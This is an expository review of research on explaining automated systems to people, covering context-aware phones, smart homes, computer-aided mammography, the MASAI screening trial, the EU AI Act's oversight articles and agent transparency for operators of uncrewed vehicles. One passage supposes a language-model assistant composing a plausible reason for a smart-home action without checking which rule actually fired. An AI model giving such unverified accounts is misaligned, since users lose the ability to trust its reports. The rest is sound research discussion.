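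Unlike that experiment, which gave people explanations whether or not they wanted them, Lim and Dey's *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application* (2011) let people choose whether to see them. Their prototype, Laksa, showed a person's contacts whether she was available, based on her location, her movements, nearby sounds, her calendar, her phone's ringer setting and who was asking. Users could tap a question, such as why it had listed them as available, why it had not listed them as busy, or how certain it was. The twelve people who completed the study went to real places on a university campus, including a library and a gym, while the researchers fed the prototype sensor data recorded earlier.

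In one scenario, a participant was squatting to find a book on the lowest library shelf when her phone rang loudly with a call from a co-worker. The system, Laksa, had placed her in her office and listed her as available. People used the explanations most when they thought the system had done something unexpected, as it had here. Many began by asking "why", apparently because they already had that question in mind. They often didn't ask "why not", though the answer would have shown them which condition had failed. Instead they looked up the general rule for the status they had expected and compared it with the current readings themselves.

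This led to mistakes. One woman in the library scenario looked up when Laksa would list her as partly available, saw the condition "Library", and thought the system had located her correctly. The photocopier's users had made a similar error when they read a reason written for everyone as a diagnosis of their own case. In another scenario, the system reported with 93 per cent certainty that the sound near a friend was music. A participant accepted this because the figure was above 90, but the friend was in a meeting. A system that followed Bellotti and Edwards's rule would have treated 93 per cent as slight doubt and gone ahead, so the rule works only as well as the system's estimate of its own reliability.

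The explanations also changed whom people blamed and how harshly. After the library call, everyone in that scenario came to blame Laksa. They then learned that it had sensed the location poorly and that the office and library were close together. Three forgave it because they now saw that the task was hard. Two judged it more harshly because they had expected it to locate people indoors as precisely as satellite navigation does outdoors. Lim and Dey therefore called explanations a double-edged sword. A designer who adds them only to increase trust may be disappointed, although users presumably should trust an unreliable sensor less.

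A study of twelve people in staged situations cannot show how common any of this is, but more recent work on household robots supports the point about surprise. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) gave people written scenarios in which a robot did something odd during a household task. Participants rated their surprise on a five-point scale and said whether they wanted an explanation. The more surprised they were, the more likely they were to want one. Surprise was far from a complete predictor, though, scoring 0.21 on a measure of fit where 0 means it explained nothing.

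### Donald's house

Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues (2019), in *Breaching the future*, asked what people would expect of a home that acted largely by itself. Because almost nobody lived in one, they showed people slides about a man called Donald who did. Twenty staff from the researchers' university and 12 visitors to a technology festival took part, in two workshops. In the first set of slides, the house quietly kept Donald warm, restocked his fridge and lowered his bills. In the second, windows opened for no visible reason, unwanted groceries arrived, lights went off while he was using them, and the house sent his old car for recycling without asking him.

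The method follows Garfinkel, who disrupted ordinary situations to bring out expectations that people rarely put into words. At first the participants liked the technology and dismissed Donald's troubles as faults that engineers would fix. They objected when they imagined the house as their own.

Participants wanted to know what the house was about to do, why, and on whose behalf. One man asked whether advice to replace his car came from a company he was paying for a service or from one that wanted to sell cars. Another participant imagined the house ordering a part for a broken washing machine. The owner might understand the order and still not know whether the part was good value or merely profitable for the manufacturer. Bellotti and Edwards's definition of intelligibility does not quite cover this, because a house could show what it knows, how it knows it and what it is doing without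 showing who gains.

Participants also wanted explanations before or during the action. A full explanation of the carbon savings would have been little use to Donald once the car had gone.

They did not ask to see how the system worked inside. One man pointed out that people happily live with gas boilers they don't understand, and another replied that people do understand the thermostat. Nilsson and colleagues contrast this with Dourish's approach, which reveals some of the mechanism. The two can be reconciled, because the file-copying account shows only the few stages that affect the user's next step. A user whose file has not arrived needs to know where the data stopped, just as one whose window has just opened needs to know whether it will close before she goes out.

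Even a well-explained action could be the wrong one. Participants did not want windows open while they were away, or while they were trying to listen to something in a home beside a busy road. They worried that a five-year-old might shout for chocolate and popcorn and the house would order them instead of checking with whoever was paying, as it should. Timing also mattered. One man imagined coming through the door with fifteen shopping bags while the house asked him if he had bought carrots.

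In a discussion of control, one participant asked for an off switch, citing a car that refuses to start for a driver who has been drinking. The refusal could keep him from getting someone who is bleeding to death to a hospital, though it might otherwise seem sensible. Another participant replied that nobody would want the switch to work at 70 miles an hour. A third suggested a sliding scale, so that people could turn off some functions and keep others.

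The workshops are better evidence of which expectations people have than of how much those expectations matter to them. The participants were largely designers, IT professionals, students and academics, and the slides invited complaints. One man protested that nobody would program a house so stupidly. Nilsson and colleagues reply that any competent adult shares these expectations, so a small group can reveal them. That is plausible for the rule that small children may not spend their parents' money, but it doesn't help determine how many interruptions a household would accept to get advance notice. People who say in a workshop that they want to be told about every action may turn off the messages within a week.

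### When disclosure becomes a nuisance

Nilsson and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a house would be unbearable if it explained why every time it adjusted a radiator. They add that designers can't just exempt trivial actions, because whether an action is trivial depends on the circumstances. Opening a window is trivial on most days, but not when the baby has just fallen asleep.

Too much detail does harm even when people have asked for it. Laksa offered up to nine reasons for one status, and one participant complained that the more explanations she read, the less information she got about her friend. Another suggested a limit of three or four reasons. Most people attended to one to three features of a sound or movement.

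The findings on surprise suggest leaving most explanations until someone asks, because surprised people know that they have a question. But this works only for actions that people can notice. Someone might ask why a lamp came on unexpectedly, but the researchers whom PEPYS tracked had no reason to ask anything, and neither would someone whose notes had gone to the next room. Systems that record, store or pass on information therefore need to signal this without being asked. The signal can be slight. Apple's folder sounds used a short noise to tell people that they had a visitor, without stopping their work. Even an unobtrusive signal can bring unwelcome news, but the people who felt invaded were upset by the visits, which would have continued without their knowledge if the sounds had been silenced.

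Irreversible actions are another exception. An explanation on request comes too late for Donald's car.

### Explaining the lamp in 2025

Many automated homes run on rules that residents set up, such as one that turns on a lamp when the television is on. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) presents an explanation system built for such homes. In the paper's example, Alice finds the living room lamp on when she expected it to be off. A causal explanation describes the rule that turned it on, while a counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the lamp to be off, such as the television having been off.

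To find the counterfactual, the program identifies the rules that produced the unwanted state and any rules that could have produced the wanted one. It then searches for the smallest change that would have given Alice what she expected, generally discarding changes she could not make, such as a change in the weather. It also checks whether another rule would immediately restore the condition she had removed. If so, the explanation must address that rule too, because otherwise Alice could follow the advice and the lamp would turn back on.

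Seventeen people compared causal and counterfactual explanations. They liked the simpler wording of causal explanations and preferred them when time was short, but preferred counterfactual ones when they wanted to solve a problem. Trapp and colleagues measured preference in a small group, and people might fix the lamp just as quickly with the explanation they liked less.

By the principles of 2001, this system does well at showing how it interpreted the situation and giving Alice something she can do about it. It also meets Dourish's requirement fairly closely, because it derives the explanation from the rules that operate the lamp. An assistant that uses a language model to talk to residents could lose this advantage. If Alice asked about the lamp, the assistant might look up which rule had fired, or it might compose a likely reason without checking, and she could not tell from the wording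 which it had done.

The system does less for Alice before the event, since it gives her an explanation only after the lamp has surprised her. Its counterfactual template has slots for the device, the expected state and the changes, but none for a person, which an explanation in a shared home may need. If her flatmate wrote the rule last night, Alice needs to talk to him, and switching off the television may only start an argument.

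Bellotti and Edwards wanted people to be visible to one another and to control what others learn about them. Their principles do not resolve the conflict between these aims in a home full of sensors, where explaining the system often means reporting on the residents. If Alice asks why the hall light came on at two in the morning, the true answer may be that her teenage son had just come in. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) proposes that a home system should give each person only part of its reasoning, chosen to suit what that person already knows. This approach, called recipient design, would spare Alice a list of rules she wrote herself. The system could also leave out details to protect her son, but it would then be giving her an incomplete answer for his sake, and somebody in the household would have to decide whether to allow that.

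## A computer aid for reading mammograms

An automated home has to make sense to the people who live in it. This is harder to achieve with a machine in a hospital, because the person using it must also make her own decisions understandable to colleagues, sometimes years later. Breast screening is a well-studied example. In the 1990s Mark Hartswood and Rob Procter, computer scientists at the University of Edinburgh, began studying how radiologists read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and what changed when a computer marked the films.

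### Two readers and a form

*Computer-Aided Mammography* (Hartswood and Procter, 1999) describes fieldwork at six British screening centres. The readers, most of them radiologists, examined 50 to 150 mammograms in a session and decided which women to recall for further tests. Screening found cancer in fewer than seven women in a thousand. The early signs of cancer could be faint, such as a cluster of tiny calcium specks or a dense patch with a blurred edge, and harmless features looked much the same. A woman could die if the readers missed her cancer, but needless recalls frightened women and took up clinic time.

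At most of the centres, two people normally read each film. Four centres recalled a woman if either reader wanted to. Another asked a third reader to settle disagreements, and at the sixth the two readers discussed them.

The readers wrote on a paper form with a simple outline of each breast. *Accounts, Accountability and Agency for Safe and Ethical AI* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2020) reproduces one of these forms. The radiographer who took the images had noted that the woman had pain in her left breast and arm, which her doctor thought was muscular. The first radiologist marked a feature and wrote "new". The second added "BT I think, HRT related", meaning that it was probably ordinary breast tissue changed by hormone replacement therapy.

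At two of the six centres, first readers also left notes on films they had judged normal. "Comp CC OK" meant that a suspicious patch did not appear in the second view of the same breast, so it was only overlapping tissue. "NRC" stood for "no real change" since the last visit. One reader said such notes were useful "to let them know that you've seen it". Without a note, a colleague who noticed the patch could not tell whether the first reader had considered it or missed it.

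Second readers also used their colleagues' decisions to check themselves. One compared his decisions with the first reader's and found that, when they differed, he had seen the feature and dismissed it about three times in four, and had overlooked it the rest of the time. Centres also relied on second readers to supervise trainees. On one film, a trainee had asked for a recall but added that the case was probably all right, and the senior reader crossed out the request.

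These accounts had a drawback, because a colleague's opinion can sway a reader who is supposed to judge independently. Some readers tried not to look at the first reader's comments until they had made up their own minds. One centre recorded decisions on a computer that hid the first reader's opinion from the second.

### Marks that meant "look here"

Hartswood and Procter were on the team developing PROMAM, a program that searched mammograms for clusters of calcium specks and for dense patches with blurred edges. It printed a small copy of the films on paper, with an irregular outline around each possible cluster and an ellipse around each possible patch.

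PROMAM's designers wanted it to help readers only with cancers they had not properly looked at. Researchers who track readers' eye movements distinguish these from cancers that a reader looks at but judges harmless. When PROMAM marked part of a film, the reader was supposed to examine that part and decide from the film alone whether anything there was suspicious. She was not supposed to infer anything from the absence of a mark.

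The designers had good reason to limit the marks in this way. The program searched more consistently than a tired person but was much worse at telling harmless features from dangerous ones. *Prompting in practice* (Hartswood, Procter and Williams, 1998) reports its performance on 2,002 old cases, 102 of them cancers. It detected 93.8 per cent of the calcium clusters it was supposed to find and 72.9 per cent of the dense patches, but it put false calcium marks on 54 per cent of cases and false patch marks on 66 per cent.

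### Finding reasons for the marks

In an early study, three radiologists thought aloud as they went through 144 cases with PROMAM's marks. They kept trying to work out why the program had marked each spot, rather than just glancing at it and moving on.

One radiologist was surprised that the program had marked calcium in the arteries of one breast but not the other, because she considered both equally harmless. The program applied a simple rule about clusters of specks. An artery that has only begun to calcify can look like a broken line of specks, which satisfied the rule.

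Another film had a small ellipse inside a large one. One radiologist thought the large ellipse covered too wide an area and the small one was in the wrong place. A colleague found the large one helpful and wondered whether the small one meant that there was a second mass inside the first. In fact the two ellipses were unrelated, because the program searched for patches at four different sizes and ran each search independently.

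The radiologists also came to believe that PROMAM marked asymmetries, places where one breast looked different from the other. This was a sensible guess, since asymmetry can be a sign of cancer, but the program did not look for it. It tended to mark dense tissue, which is sometimes asymmetrical. The radiologists assumed that each mark had a good medical reason, but the marks followed rules that a radiologist would not use.

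The mistaken belief about asymmetry could have done harm. One radiologist saw some asymmetries that the program had left unmarked and described the comfort of thinking "it's seen it and dismissed it", when the program had not assessed them. A line on the printed sheet listing the two things the program searched for might have prevented this. The photocopier's users similarly needed a message that its designers could easily have supplied.

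A mark with no visible cause was more troubling. One radiologist overruled the program when it marked calcium, only because she could not see any there. She knew that people overlook faint signs of cancer and that the program was meant to catch them.

False marks were sometimes useful. One radiologist, reading a breast full of confusing patches, found it helpful that the program had picked out two for a second look. Another accepted a mark for calcium where there was plainly none, because it lay in a part of the breast where readers easily miss cancers. The radiologists also said that false marks helped them learn how the program behaved. After a while, they remembered enough past marks to explain new ones. Hartswood and Procter call this remembered history the system's biography.

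### When a mark became evidence

The Edinburgh team then ran a trial in which five radiologists read the 2,002 old cases. For each case, one radiologist read the films with the program's marks and another read them without. Before starting, all five were trained in how the program worked, what it would miss and what it would mark wrongly. The trainers stressed that a mark was only a reason to look.

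The training helped the radiologists explain some of the marks, but it did not stop them from treating marks as evidence. In 11 of 16 interviews after sessions with the marks, radiologists said the marks had affected at least one recall decision. In some of these cases, a mark drew attention to something the radiologist had overlooked, as the designers intended. In others, the radiologist had already seen the feature but could not decide whether to recall the woman. "There was one where I was undecided, and it was prompted," said one radiologist, who recalled the woman.

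In their recall decisions, too, the radiologists agreed with the program more often when they could see its marks. Sixty-nine women were recalled only by the radiologist who had the marks, and the program had marked the feature in question in 35 of these cases. Another 96 were recalled only by the radiologist without the marks, and the program had marked the feature in 31. The figures cannot show whether the marks helped the radiologists find things or swayed their judgement.

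The radiologists also learned to predict about half of the marks, and they dismissed these quickly. Hartswood and colleagues encourage this, since a reader who predicts a mark has already examined the film. They worry more about readers who looked only at the printed sheet and dismissed marks because of their shape or position. One radiologist said the program was always "crying wolf" at the bottom edge of the film, and that it would be awful if there were a cancer there one day.

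### An experiment with wrong marks

Stronger evidence on wrong marks comes from research on R2 ImageChecker, a commercial tool of the same kind. *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) reanalysed a British trial in which 50 readers judged 180 cases, including 60 cancers, once with the tool's marks and once without. On average, the marks made no significant difference.

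This average does not show that the tool had both helpful and harmful effects. Alberdi and colleagues looked at cases in which a reader judged a cancer correctly either with the tool's marks or without them, but not both. When the tool had marked the cancer correctly, readers were right only with the marks 147 times and only without them 113 times. When it had missed the cancer, they were right only with the marks 73 times and only without them 89 times.

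The trial contained few missed cancers, so the researchers ran an experiment with more of them. Twenty readers from the trial judged 60 new cases with the tool's marks. Thirty of the cases were cancers, and the tool had missed 20, either by marking the wrong place or by leaving the film unmarked. A separate group of 19 readers with similar experience judged the same cases without the tool. The researchers excluded six cancers that probably did not show on the films. Of the other 24, readers with the tool recalled 61 per cent on average, compared with 73 per cent for readers without it. The difference was particularly large for cancers on unmarked films.

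The experiment shows that skilled professionals can do worse with a tool than without it when the tool is wrong. The gap of 12 percentage points is not an estimate of the effect in a clinic, where cancers are rare and the tool would miss a much smaller share of them. The two groups were also made up of different people, although the researchers matched them for experience.

Alberdi and colleagues think the readers were behaving rationally. Most films carried at least one mark, usually a false one, so an unmarked film stood out, and it was usually normal. Readers may have noticed something doubtful, seen that the tool had not marked it, and dismissed it. The researchers found no evidence for the other explanation, that readers searched unmarked films less carefully. The difference matters for training, because telling readers to search the whole film would not help someone who has already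 seen the cancer and been reassured by the lack of a mark.

The tool and the readers also tended to fail on the same cases. Readers working without the tool made more mistakes on the cancers it missed than on those it marked, so its help was least reliable on the cases where they needed it most. Alberdi and colleagues suggest two remedies, neither of which requires the tool to explain anything. One is to tune such tools to the cases that people find hard, even if this does not improve their average accuracy. The other is to slip a few test cases with wrong marks into the normal workload, to remind readers how the tool can fail.

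### Formal, situated and natural accounts

In *Holding AI to Account* (2022), Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield use the screening fieldwork to divide accounts into formal, situated and natural ones.

A formal account, such as the completed screening form, does not depend on the situation in which someone reads it. If a woman later develops cancer and somebody questions the decision, the form shows who judged what.

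A situated account fits a particular person and moment. "BT I think, HRT related" is an example, because the radiologist was replying to her colleague's mark on the same form and could assume that another radiologist would understand the abbreviations. People design situated accounts for their recipients and can repair them if they are misunderstood.

Natural accountability means that people can understand each other's actions without explanation. A radiologist who measures a patch on a film with her fingers does not explain this to the radiologist beside her, because their shared training makes the gesture obvious.

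The categories overlap. The form is a formal record, but a specialist wrote the notes on it for another specialist, and a patient's lawyer might need help to read them.

PROMAM's marks did not fit any of these categories well. Procter and colleagues say that such a tool supplied half of an account, because it marked something as suspicious without giving a reason. The radiologist had to supply the reason, and if she disagreed, she also had to explain why the mark was wrong. One decided that the computer had picked up a flaw in the film, adding that "it's often along the edge of the film". The tool's designers hoped that one reader with the tool could replace two, but its marks added to this work, which a note from a first reader would have saved her.

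Procter and colleagues liken formal accounts to explanations of how an AI system performs in general, such as its accuracy for each type of feature in each region of the breast. They liken situated accounts to explanations of a single result. One technique produces a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced the result. Another describes the smallest change to the image that would have changed the result. The second comparison overstates how closely these techniques resemble situated accounts. A heat map is specific to the film, but it is the same for a trainee and a consultant, and the software cannot detect that either has misunderstood it. Procter and colleagues partly recognise this, and suggest offering several kinds of explanation for readers to choose from.

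They also propose turning the system's biography into a shared, searchable record of the cases it had assessed, how readers responded, and the eventual diagnoses. A radiologist puzzled by a mark at the edge of a film could look up earlier marks in the same place and see how many had been cancers. The record would be much more reliable than her memory, but someone would have to maintain it.

### Whether the organisation needs an account

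Procter and colleagues argue that an AI system's account must suit the organisation as well as the person at the screen. Professionals have to justify their decisions to colleagues and employers, and the system's account is part of what they use to do so. Procter and colleagues therefore find most research on explaining AI too narrow, because it considers only one person and one system.

In the fieldwork, the notes, the supervision of trainees and the readers' checks on their own performance all depended on a second reader, so replacing one reader with a tool would have removed all three. A designer who watched only one radiologist would have missed this and concluded that she needed help finding cancers. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, likewise finds that research on human-centred AI mostly neglects the organisation, though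 his cases come from industrial maintenance.

But organisations that do the same work have different needs. At one of the six centres, about half the films had only one reader, and when there were two, the computer hid the first reader's opinion from the second. That centre evidently managed without notes passing between readers, though the reader who compared his decisions with a colleague's worked there and got the same feedback that way. An explanation attached to each mark might suit a centre that trains new readers through discussion but be unwelcome at one that wants independent opinions.

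The reasons also may not have to come from the machine. A radiologist who recalls a woman because of a blurred patch can record the patch, whether or not a computer pointed it out. Procter and colleagues also studied the meetings where surgeons, radiologists, pathologists and nurses decide on treatment, which they consider the most important place for an AI system's accounts. But by then the pathologist has usually examined a tissue sample, which is far better evidence of cancer than any mark on a film.

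The argument is strongest when the mark itself decided the matter. If a radiologist was undecided until she saw the mark, the only reason she could honestly have written down was that the computer had marked the spot. Neither she nor a colleague reading this could tell whether it was a good reason.

None of this research compared a tool that gave organisational accounts with one that did not. Procter and colleagues say that the inability of the tool in their study to account for its behaviour was part of why it failed to improve screening and was never adopted. But the tool also produced a great many false marks, which could explain much of the failure on their own. Procter and colleagues reply that even an accurate system would need to give accounts, because its accuracy can vary between types of cancer, between hospitals and over time.

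### The Swedish trial

Screening systems have improved greatly since then. MASAI, a Swedish trial run by Lund University, enrolled women between April 2021 and December 2022. According to the university, an AI system gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious findings on the images. The score is a judgement about how likely cancer is, which PROMAM's designers had deliberately avoided giving.

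*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with the AI system or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

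| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI system as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, and the rate just met this test. The result does not show that AI reduced interval cancers, although the news site ecancer reported a 12 per cent reduction. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant. Earlier results, summarised in Nordic Life Science's *AI*, showed that screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers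 and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, with no increase in false alarms.

The higher sensitivity came mostly from these extra cancers. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. The difference in interval cancers was only about 11. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm, but the trial's two-year follow-up cannot show how many.

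These results give some reason to doubt that a screening system must explain its findings. The women in the AI group were screened at least as well as the others, though the system gave radiologists only a number and some marks. Most patients would presumably prefer this system to one that gave full explanations but found fewer cancers.

In Procter and colleagues' terms, though, the trial is a very good formal account. A health service can cite it to justify buying the system. It is much less useful to a radiologist who sees a mark she cannot explain, because good average performance does not show whether the system is right about this film. The results also support the warning that performance varies. Sensitivity improved across age groups and levels of breast density, and for invasive cancers, but not for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

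MASAI compared whole ways of organising screening, so it cannot show whether the radiologists understood the marks or whether explanations would have helped them. Its main outcomes also did not cover the other work that second readers do, such as reading a colleague's notes or noticing that a trainee's judgement is slipping. When a film with a low score goes to a single radiologist, there is no second reader to do this. A screening service could replace some of this work with regular audits and training sets, but it would have to plan for checks that double reading provided automatically.

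### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI that forms part of a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale. This will normally include software that helps diagnose cancer.

Article 13 requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that the organisation using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. They must also cover any features that help to explain its output. The article does not require a reason for every mark, so a risk score with clear instructions could probably satisfy it.

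Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use it, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop it safely. The maker must enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

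As adopted, the Act applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as 2 August 2028. Either way, as of December 2026 the two articles do not yet bind the makers of screening systems.

The two articles partly address the organisation, since the information Article 13 requires is meant for the hospital or screening service as well as the radiologist. They would also have required PROMAM's makers to tell users much of what their training already covered. That training did not stop radiologists from treating marks as evidence, so awareness of automation bias may not help much by itself. The right to override helps most when the system has marked something, because on an unmarked film the radiologist has nothing to reject and may not realise that the missing mark has influenced her.

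## A planning aid for operators of uncrewed vehicles

PROMAM marked films without giving reasons, so radiologists had to work them out. Military researchers have studied software that does give reasons, for a job that allows much less time to consider them. One person directs several uncrewed vehicles, such as aircraft, boats or trucks, and a program, which researchers call an agent, recommends what the vehicles should do next. The operator can accept or override each recommendation. Some are wrong, so she has to judge each one, often within seconds.

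### Why the operator has to check

Armed forces want one person to supervise more vehicles, but people soon reach their limits. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes simulated reconnaissance missions in which one operator controlled four vehicles. Even in benign conditions, the workload exceeded the acceptable limit for most of the mission, and performance suffered particularly when the operator had to communicate.

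An agent can choose vehicles and plot routes for the operator. She then no longer works through the details herself, so she knows less about the plan when the agent makes a mistake. She may also have information that the agent lacks, such as what her commander wants or what somebody has just reported by radio.

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, list the possible outcomes when an operator reviews an agent's plan. The operator does well if she accepts a good plan or replaces a bad one with a better one. She can also err by rejecting a good plan, accepting a bad one, or replacing a bad one with something no better. Chen and colleagues therefore do not expect transparency to increase trust. If the display reveals that the agent is unreliable, the operator should trust it less.

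### Three levels of transparency

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model draws on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which divides a person's awareness of a changing situation into noticing what is there, understanding what it means and foreseeing what will happen next. The model divides the information an agent's display should contain in a similar way.

Suppose an operator is guarding a harbour at night with two aircraft, and a vessel has stopped near the fuel dock. The agent recommends sending the second aircraft to identify it.

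| Level | What the operator learns | What the display might contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the agent is doing or proposing | Aircraft 2 will fly to the vessel by the northern route. Aircraft 1 will stay at the gate. |
| 2 | Why | Aircraft 1 is closer but has no night camera. Aircraft 2 has enough fuel to get there and back. |
| 3 | What the agent expects, and how certain this is | Aircraft 2 should arrive in 5 to 9 minutes and will probably be able to identify the vessel. The wind report is three hours old. |

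With only the first level, the operator can see that the agent has passed over the closer aircraft, and she might reject the plan for that reason. The second level shows her why the agent chose a farther one. The third shows her that the arrival time depends on an old wind report, which she may be able to check.

An operator does not always need all three levels of the display, even though each level in Endsley's theory builds on the one before. If she is short of time, the plan and its likely result may be enough.

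All this information takes time to read, so Chen and colleagues look for ways to show it graphically. In one proposal they describe, by Kilgore and Voshell, a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner the vehicle can arrive and fainter the less suitable the vehicle is for the task. The operator would see a large, faint icon for the closer aircraft and understand why the agent had not chosen that aircraft.

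Uncertainty is harder to show because people misjudge probabilities. A rise from 95 to 99 per cent looks slight, but the odds rise from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues suggest using ranges and graphics instead of bare numbers, along with special training. They also recommend stating the chance that a mission will succeed rather than the chance that it will fail, because people take more risks when they see a choice in terms of losses. This wording influences the operator as well as informing her, although the opposite wording would influence her too.

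### Choosing between two plans

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested an agent that recommended a first and second choice of plan for each mission. Participants used a computer to give orders to a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. They each completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different level of transparency in each block. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

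As transparency increased, participants performed better, trusted the agent more and found it more usable. Their workload did not rise, by their own ratings or by objective measures, and they did not take longer to respond. This was encouraging, because earlier research had found that transparency improved decisions but required more time and effort from operators. Perhaps reading the agent's reasons took no longer than working them out unaided.

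The rise in trust is harder to interpret. The agent made the same number of mistakes in every block, so participants must have trusted it too little at first or too much at the end. Since their decisions also improved, the extra trust probably did little harm.

*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that showing uncertainty information did not increase operators' trust further. A related study, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), evaluated an interface based on the three-level model. Participants seemed to find the display less usable when it showed uncertainty, but they performed better. A designer who asked only which display they preferred might have removed information that helped them.

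### Rerouting a convoy

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) found in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* that more information could also make decisions worse. In two experiments at the US Army Research Laboratory, participants supervised a simulated convoy made up of their own crewed vehicle, an uncrewed aircraft and an uncrewed ground vehicle. Icons on a map marked possible dangers ahead, such as a roadside bomb or dense fog. When the convoy approached one, an agent called RoboLeader recommended a detour.

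The participant had 15 seconds to acknowledge the recommendation. If she did not, the convoy would stay on its original route. Once she acknowledged it, the simulation paused until she accepted or rejected the detour. She also had to watch camera feeds for threats, answer questions about the situation, and read messages from command, some of which were meant for other units. Messages from command and the agent together arrived about every thirty seconds.

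In some messages, command told participants whether a danger on the map was real or had passed. Participants who read that the road was clear were supposed to reject the detour. Each person completed three missions of about half an hour, and two of the six recommendations in each mission were wrong.

Sixty people completed each experiment, with twenty at each of three levels of explanation. The first group saw only the recommendation. The second also saw a reason, for example "Recommend revise convoy route due to Potential IED" (a roadside bomb). The third saw the recommendation, the reason, and how many hours earlier the agent had received the report.

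In the first experiment, the researchers told participants nothing about the detour except that it was at least as safe as the original route. In the second, the map also showed dangers on the detour. The agent's reasons became much longer, because they covered every danger and the weight the agent had given it.

| Average per participant | Recommendation only | With a reason | With a reason and its age |
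|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: wrong recommendations accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| First experiment: correct decisions, out of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Second experiment: wrong recommendations accepted, out of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Second experiment: correct decisions, out of 18 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |

In the first experiment, participants accepted wrong recommendations about two thirds less often when they were given a short reason. Eight people accepted all six wrong recommendations, and six of them had seen no reasons. The reason added little new information, since the danger was already on the map. It may have helped by reminding participants which danger to compare with command's messages.

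Adding the age of the report undid most of this improvement. Wright and colleagues conclude that the extra detail was ambiguous and encouraged complacency, meaning that people deferred to the agent when they should have questioned it. The researchers had explained what the number of hours meant but not how to use it, so one participant might have discounted a six-hour-old report while another ignored its age.

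The evidence for complacency is weaker than the evidence that people made more mistakes. Wright and colleagues treat quick decisions as a possible sign of complacency, but participants who saw the age of the report took about as long over the wrong recommendations as everyone else, between seven and eight seconds on average. The group given a plain reason accepted the fewest wrong recommendations but was the quickest when it did accept them. Accepting a needless detour was also not very reckless, since participants had been assured of its safety. Some may have preferred to be careful.

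The group given a plain reason made the best decisions but trusted the agent least, scoring it 54 on a scale from 12 to 84. The group that also saw the age of the report scored it 62. A manufacturer that chose between these displays by how much operators trusted them would therefore have picked the wrong one. Wright and colleagues think that a moderate amount of explanation made people more critical. Under Chen and colleagues' model, that would be a good response to an agent that is wrong a third of the time.

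Explanation had little effect in the second experiment. The differences in wrong acceptances were too small to be statistically significant, and even people who saw no reasons rarely accepted a wrong recommendation. But the fuller map was not a clear success, because people also rejected more good recommendations. Judging from the scores, they turned down three or four of the twelve correct detours, compared with about one in the first experiment. Participants averaged little more than 13 correct decisions out of 18, while accepting every recommendation would have given 12.

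Wright and colleagues suggest this happened because the map showed one piece of information about the original route and two about the detour, which gave participants more grounds for rejecting the detour than for accepting it. They warn that the two experiments don't fairly compare less information with more. The longer explanations also took attention away from other work, since participants with the most detail spotted significantly fewer threats on the cameras.

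### What differed between the experiments

The results of Mercado and colleagues and of Wright and colleagues conflict less than they appear to. Both found that people made better decisions when the agent's display gave more than a recommendation, at least in the first convoy experiment. They differ on the effect of the highest level, but the convoy's highest level did not meet the three-level model's requirements, because it gave no forecast of what would happen on either route and no estimate of how likely the danger was. Participants had to work out for themselves how the age of a report affected how certain the agent should be.

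Participants also faced different choices. Mercado and colleagues gave their participants two plans to compare. Participants in the first convoy experiment could only accept or reject a detour they knew almost nothing about, and more detail about the danger on the original route could not make up for that.

The designs of the experiments may matter as well. Mercado and colleagues' participants used all three levels, so they could compare the displays and had practice with the task, whereas each of Wright and colleagues' participants saw only one level. No experiment has varied these things one at a time with the same agent, so we cannot tell which of them accounts for the difference. It still seems fairly clear that a designer who adds a fact to a display should also show what the operator can conclude from it. The harbour display would be better if it stated how much the old wind report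 could change the arrival time.

### From the laboratory to operations

The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* finds indications that people perform better when an agent presents proposals and states its reasons, and suggests that a well-designed display would not increase mental workload. It also finds that the effects vary with the task, the type of agent, the amount of information and how well the display fits that information into the operator's main screen.

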